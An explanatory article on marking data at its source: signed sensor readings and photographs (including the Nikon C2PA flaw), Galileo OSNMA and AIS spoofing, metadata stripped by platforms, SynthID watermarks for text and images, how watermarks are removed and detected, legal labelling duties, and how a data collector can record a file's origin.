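Marking data at its source can show where a record came from, but not whether the event behind it was real. One strategy is to mark genuine data by having a thermometer or camera sign what it records, so a user can check later that the file came from that device and hasn't changed. The signature doesn't reveal whether someone held a heater next to the thermometer. The other strategy is to mark synthetic data by having the generator hide a pattern in its output that a detector can find, which doesn't help with generators that don't add one. Copying and editing can also remove either kind of mark.

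### How a thermometer could sign a reading

A signing device holds a *private key*, a secret number that should never leave its chip. Anyone may know the matching *public key*. When the thermometer takes a reading, its software writes a short message containing the station's identifier, the time, a running count and the temperature. It then hashes the message, combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature, and sends the message and signature together.

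In RSA, one of the older methods, the signature *s* of a hash *h* is

*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*

where *d* is the private key and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The public key consists of *n* and a second number, *e*, chosen so that

*h* = *s*^*e* mod *n*

Suppose *n* is 33, *d* is 7 and *e* is 3. If the hash is 4, the device calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, so the signature is 16. The user calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, and compares this with a fresh hash of the message. If someone has changed the temperature and the new hash is 5, the two numbers don't match and the check fails. A forger could break this small example, because 33 is 3 × 11 and anyone who knows the factors can work out *d*. In practice *n* has more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to factor such a number in a reasonable time on an ordinary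 computer.

The user also has to know that the public key belongs to the station. An organisation called a certificate authority signs a certificate linking the key to the station, and the user has to trust that authority.

If an attacker replayed old readings, as Stuxnet did, their signatures would still be valid, but their times and running counts would be out of date. A gap in the count would show that somebody had dropped a reading.

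Ordinary processing invalidates a signature, just as tampering does. If an archive converts a signed reading of 70 °F to 21.1 °C, the hash changes and the check fails, although the value is correct. The archive can keep the original message alongside the converted value, or sign the new value itself, but that signature shows only that the archive vouches for the conversion.

### What a valid signature proves

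A valid signature shows that someone with the device's private key signed exactly this message. If the key is still secret and the device works as intended, the message came from that device and nobody has changed it since. The signature does not show whether the message describes the world correctly.

| What happened | Signature | Is the record true? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the temperature in the file | Fails | No |
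| An archive converted the units | Fails | Yes |
| Someone warmed the thermometer with a heater | Valid | Not as a record of the weather |
| A camera photographed a generated picture on a screen | Valid | Not as a record of the scene |
| A thief signed invented readings with a stolen key | Valid until the authority revokes the key | No |
| An old station sent a reading without signing it | None | Unknown |

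If the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle Airport had digitally signed its readings, the 21.9 °C reading that investigators are looking into would have had a valid signature whatever caused it. The signature would still have helped investigators by largely ruling out a change to the reading after it left the station.

A camera could make staging harder by also measuring and signing the distance to each part of the scene, which should reveal when it is pointed at a flat screen. A forger would then have to stage those measurements as well.

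### Signed photographs and the Nikon flaw

The main standard for signed media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news organisations and AI companies. Its *Content Credentials* are signed metadata that can record the camera, the editing software or the AI system that produced a file. The same format can therefore mark both genuine and synthetic pictures.

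Nikon (2024) announced Content Credentials for its Z6 III camera to verify that images were authentic. In September 2025 a user of a photography forum, Adam Horshack, got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that the camera's multiple-exposure function accepted an image from another camera and signed the combined result. Horshack did not have to break the cryptography. His first experiment used a photo of a screenshot, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), but he later got a valid signature on an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

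Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates. It then revoked all its certificates, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the credentials on existing pictures no longer count as proof of origin, so photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their proof too. Revocation works only if the program that verifies a picture checks whether its certificate has been revoked, and heise online's *Photo news* reports that other verification sites kept accepting Horshack's images.

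A stolen key causes the same problem, because the thief can sign anything. C2PA limits the damage with time-stamps from an independent service, which let an authority revoke only some of a key's signatures. If a thief took a key in June and the owner noticed in September, the authority could reject signatures from June onwards and keep the earlier ones. But the authority has to know when the theft happened, and it would still reject any genuine pictures signed between June and September.

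### Satellite navigation and ship positions

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites and from the orbit and clock data those signals carry. Someone with a transmitter can imitate the signals and mislead the receiver. Galileo, the EU's navigation system, now offers a defence called OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025), OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025 and lets users verify that the navigation data comes from Galileo and that nobody has tampered with it.

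OSNMA mostly avoids long signatures by publishing its keys late. Galileo sends a short code computed from the data and a secret key, then releases the key shortly afterwards. The receiver stores the data and the code, waits for the key, and recomputes the code. A forger who learns the key at that point is too late, provided the receiver's clock is roughly right. To prove that each key is genuine, Galileo creates them in reverse order, with each key the hash of the one it will release next:

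*K*_(i−1) = hash(*K*_i)

The receiver can check a new key by hashing it and comparing the result with the previous key, but nobody can work out the next key from an old one. A digital signature protects the start of the chain of keys.

This protects the data but not the arrival times. An attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay can still shift the calculated position, and each microsecond of delay adds about 300 metres to the measured distance. The Centre is preparing a second service that encrypts part of the signal used to measure distance, so that a forger can't generate it in advance. For now, the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts OSNMA, when used alone, to applications that don't affect human safety.

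Ships' AIS broadcasts have no such check. The Irregular Warfare Initiative notes that they travel over unprotected radio channels. The researcher Mario Balduzzi made a US-flagged ship appear in the middle of Dallas. OSNMA wouldn't have prevented this. It can help a ship's receiver calculate the right position, but it doesn't let other ships or tracking websites verify that the ship broadcast that position or sent the message at all.

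If AIS transmitters signed their messages, an outsider would need a warship's private key to fake its track. Crews could still cheat with their own equipment. In April 2020, a ship called the Giessel swapped AIS identities with a slightly smaller vessel in the Gulf of Oman and probably loaded oil at an Iranian port before swapping back. Two crews could do the same by swapping signing transmitters.

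Adding signatures to AIS would also be slow and expensive. A standard position report contains 168 bits, while a common type of digital signature takes 512. More than 400,000 AIS devices are already in use, and a data collector who rejected unsigned messages would lose data on almost all ships. Weather stations have the same problem, and rich countries would probably replace theirs first, so accepting only signed readings would make the remaining data less representative.

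### Marks that disappear on upload

A signed file often loses its signature before a dataset builder sees it. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description that users had to open. The reporters tested only one synthetic clip, but a platform that removes all such metadata will also remove the signature from a genuine photograph.

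Larger tests have measured how often platforms label AI content. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, uploaded 516 AI-generated posts to five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, or about 33%. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. These figures don't show how much metadata survived, because a platform can read a file's metadata, display a label, and still delete the metadata from the copy that users download.

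Incompatible formats explain some of the missing labels. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that Instagram seems to read IPTC's own label for AI content but not C2PA's, while LinkedIn does the opposite. Pinterest reads both but missed the version of C2PA metadata that Google used. IPTC recommends that generators write both labels.

### A watermark in the choice of words

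A watermark in the content itself can survive where metadata doesn't. Anthropic's newer models watermark text with a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, according to the company's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*, 2024) describes the three parts such a scheme needs: a source of random numbers that depends on a secret key, a rule for using them to choose tokens, and a score for detecting the watermark.

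The simplest form of SynthID-Text uses the key and the last few tokens to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. The model draws two tokens from its usual probabilities, and SynthID-Text keeps the one with the higher score, or picks one at random if the scores are equal. Each token's probability is unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, so the wording doesn't become less natural.

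If the two draws give different tokens, the chosen one has a score of 1 unless both have a score of 0, so its average score is 3/4. If they give the same token, the average is 1/2. When *D* is the chance that the draws differ, the average score is therefore

1/2 + *D*/4

*D* is close to zero after "The capital of France is", so the text gains almost no mark. When two words are equally likely, *D* is 1/2 and the average score rises to 0.625.

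Someone with the key can check a text by recomputing its scores. For unmarked text, the average score over *N* tokens has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√*N*). If a chatbot's marked text averages 0.55, a test with a 1% false positive rate will detect about 9% of texts with 100 tokens and about 80% of texts with 1,000. The full SynthID-Text method gains more evidence by running many rounds for each token, but short texts remain difficult. Anthropic also lists factual passages, code and light proofreading as difficult cases, because they leave the model few free choices.

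Editing removes a larger share of the mark than the share of words it changes. If each token's score depends on that token and the four before it, changing one token can spoil five scores. Replacing a random tenth of the tokens leaves only about 59% (0.9⁵) of the scores useful and lowers the detection rate for 1,000 tokens from about 80% to 32%.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a different text watermark against a language model that paraphrased every text. The detector caught only 34.9% of marked texts from one model and 57.0% from another, while wrongly flagging at most 1.1% of paraphrased unmarked texts. The paraphrases largely kept the original meaning, so someone could remove the mark with little loss.

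Whether invented sensor readings can carry a mark depends on how the chatbot produces them. If it writes out temperatures one by one, it can choose the last digits freely, so the numbers might carry a mark. If it instead writes a program that generates them, as GPT-4 did for the fake clinical dataset, the numbers come from the program and carry none.

### A watermark in the pixels

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe Google's watermark for pictures, which the company had added to more than ten billion images and video frames. One neural network, the encoder *f*, slightly changes a finished picture *x*. Another, the decoder *g*, decides whether a picture contains the mark. The team trained them together to minimise the average of

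ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

Here ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers, +1 means "marked", and −1 means "unmarked". The function *τ* is a random everyday change such as cropping or compression, so the networks have to learn a mark that survives it. The last condition keeps the visible difference *d* below a limit *ε*. A higher limit would allow a more robust mark, but people might notice it. Logos and nearly uniform pictures are especially hard to mark because they have little detail to hide the pattern in.

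The team expects platforms and dataset builders to run such decoders on most of the content they collect. If every picture in a collection the size of LAION-5B were genuine, a decoder with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rate the team uses for its comparisons, would wrongly flag nearly six million of them.

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 image watermarks against 34 ways of removing them. The study used 1,000 images from each of two collections and processed more than 2.8 million images in total. Some watermarks that survived ordinary changes were highly vulnerable to a second watermark added over the first.

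Many watermarks contain a message of several bits, and Abud and colleagues base their false positive rates on the assumption that each bit decoded from an unmarked picture is an independent coin toss. Under that assumption, at least 26 bits of a 32-bit message would match by chance in about 0.03% of unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues warn that simulated rates of this kind have proved misleading, and measure theirs on large sets of real pictures instead. The true rate could be much higher if, for example, a decoder tends to read the same bits from every plain sky.

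Removing a mark can leave traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that of 750 pictures from five removal methods, only one lost the mark, still matched the original, and evaded a tampering detector. But harmless editing can look like removal, so the paper recommends using such detectors for screening, not as proof.

### Generators that add no mark

Watermark tests usually start with a marked file, but someone collecting data also has to deal with unmarked ones. While OpenAI was introducing SynthID, *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined 200 pictures made with GPT-Image-2 that people had shared on X. Only 36 of them (18%) contained the watermark, and none of the genuine images did. The marked pictures began to appear on 25 April 2026. Older pictures will stay unmarked, game recordings and weather simulations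 never had a watermark, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip the watermarking step.

If a share *s* of a collection is synthetic, and a detector finds marks in a share *m* of the synthetic items, the synthetic share of the items without a detected mark is

*s*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *sm*)

If 30% of the pictures in a dataset were synthetic and 18% of those carried marks, removing every marked picture would reduce the synthetic share only to 26%. If 90% carried marks, the share would fall to 4%. But a forger can choose a generator that adds no mark, so deliberate fakes may be unmarked even when most synthetic pictures are marked.

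A mark can also make real data look synthetic. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that files translated, summarised or converted with Claude may carry a mark even if the text or data came from somewhere else. If someone asks a chatbot to turn a genuine temperature log into a chart, the chart could therefore carry an AI company's Content Credential.

### Duties to mark synthetic content

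Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and providers of older ones had until 2 December to comply. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do the marking. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, 82 companies signed the part of the code that commits them to building a detector. Since 2 August, California has also required AI providers with at least a million users to provide one.

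The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) writes that all AI-generated or modified content in the EU now requires a label. If that means a visible label, the claim is too broad, because a provider can meet its duty with a hidden watermark. Companies that publish AI text on subjects of public interest have a separate duty. *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude’s text*, a commentary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, notes that these subjects don't automatically include ordinary marketing.

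China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on content that could mislead the public, and a record in the file's metadata that the content is synthetic.

Compliance was poor when Indicator tested it. Seven of 13 large providers seemed to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. The laws also target media that people read, watch or hear. A physics program that writes simulated temperatures to a table probably falls outside them, so labelling that kind of data is up to the people who produce and collect it.

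### What a data collector can do

A collector can preserve much of this information with little effort by recording it when the data arrives. The table shows one possible record for a temperature reading.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Original message | Station, time, count, 70 °F and signature, exactly as received |
| Route | Directly from the station, on a stated date |
| Hash of the original file | Computed on arrival |
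| Signature | Valid, failed, absent or not checked |
| Origin | Observed, simulated, altered or unknown |
| Changes | Converted to 21.1 °C, with the program and version |

The original file matters most because information lost in processing can't be recovered. With the original, someone can recheck the signature, such as after an authority has revoked a key, or run a detector that didn't exist when the data arrived. For web pages, keeping the original means keeping the full server response, not just the extracted text. A collector can also have an independent service time-stamp the file's hash, which proves that the file existed by that date, even if its readings came from an old, unsigned sensor. This will help anyone who later wants data from before a particular generator appeared.

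The origin label should be in every row or file, not only in a folder name or an accompanying document, so that labels like those on Google's pseudo-stations survive copying. Software can refuse to export a row without a label, and can label an average "partly simulated" if any of its inputs were simulated. When nobody knows where a value came from, the label should be "unknown", because if the default were "observed", a simulated value with a forgotten label would be recorded as real. IPTC's Digital Source Type field already provides standard terms for the origin of pictures.

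Collectors should check for marks before they resize or convert anything, and note which detectors they used and when. Each company's detector generally looks only for that company's marks. Some are restricted, such as Anthropic's text detector, which is available only to approved organisations. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that the company's public tool draws no conclusion when it finds no mark. A collector should likewise record the origin as "unknown", because old thermometers normally don't sign their readings, and real photographs and careful fakes both normally lack watermarks.
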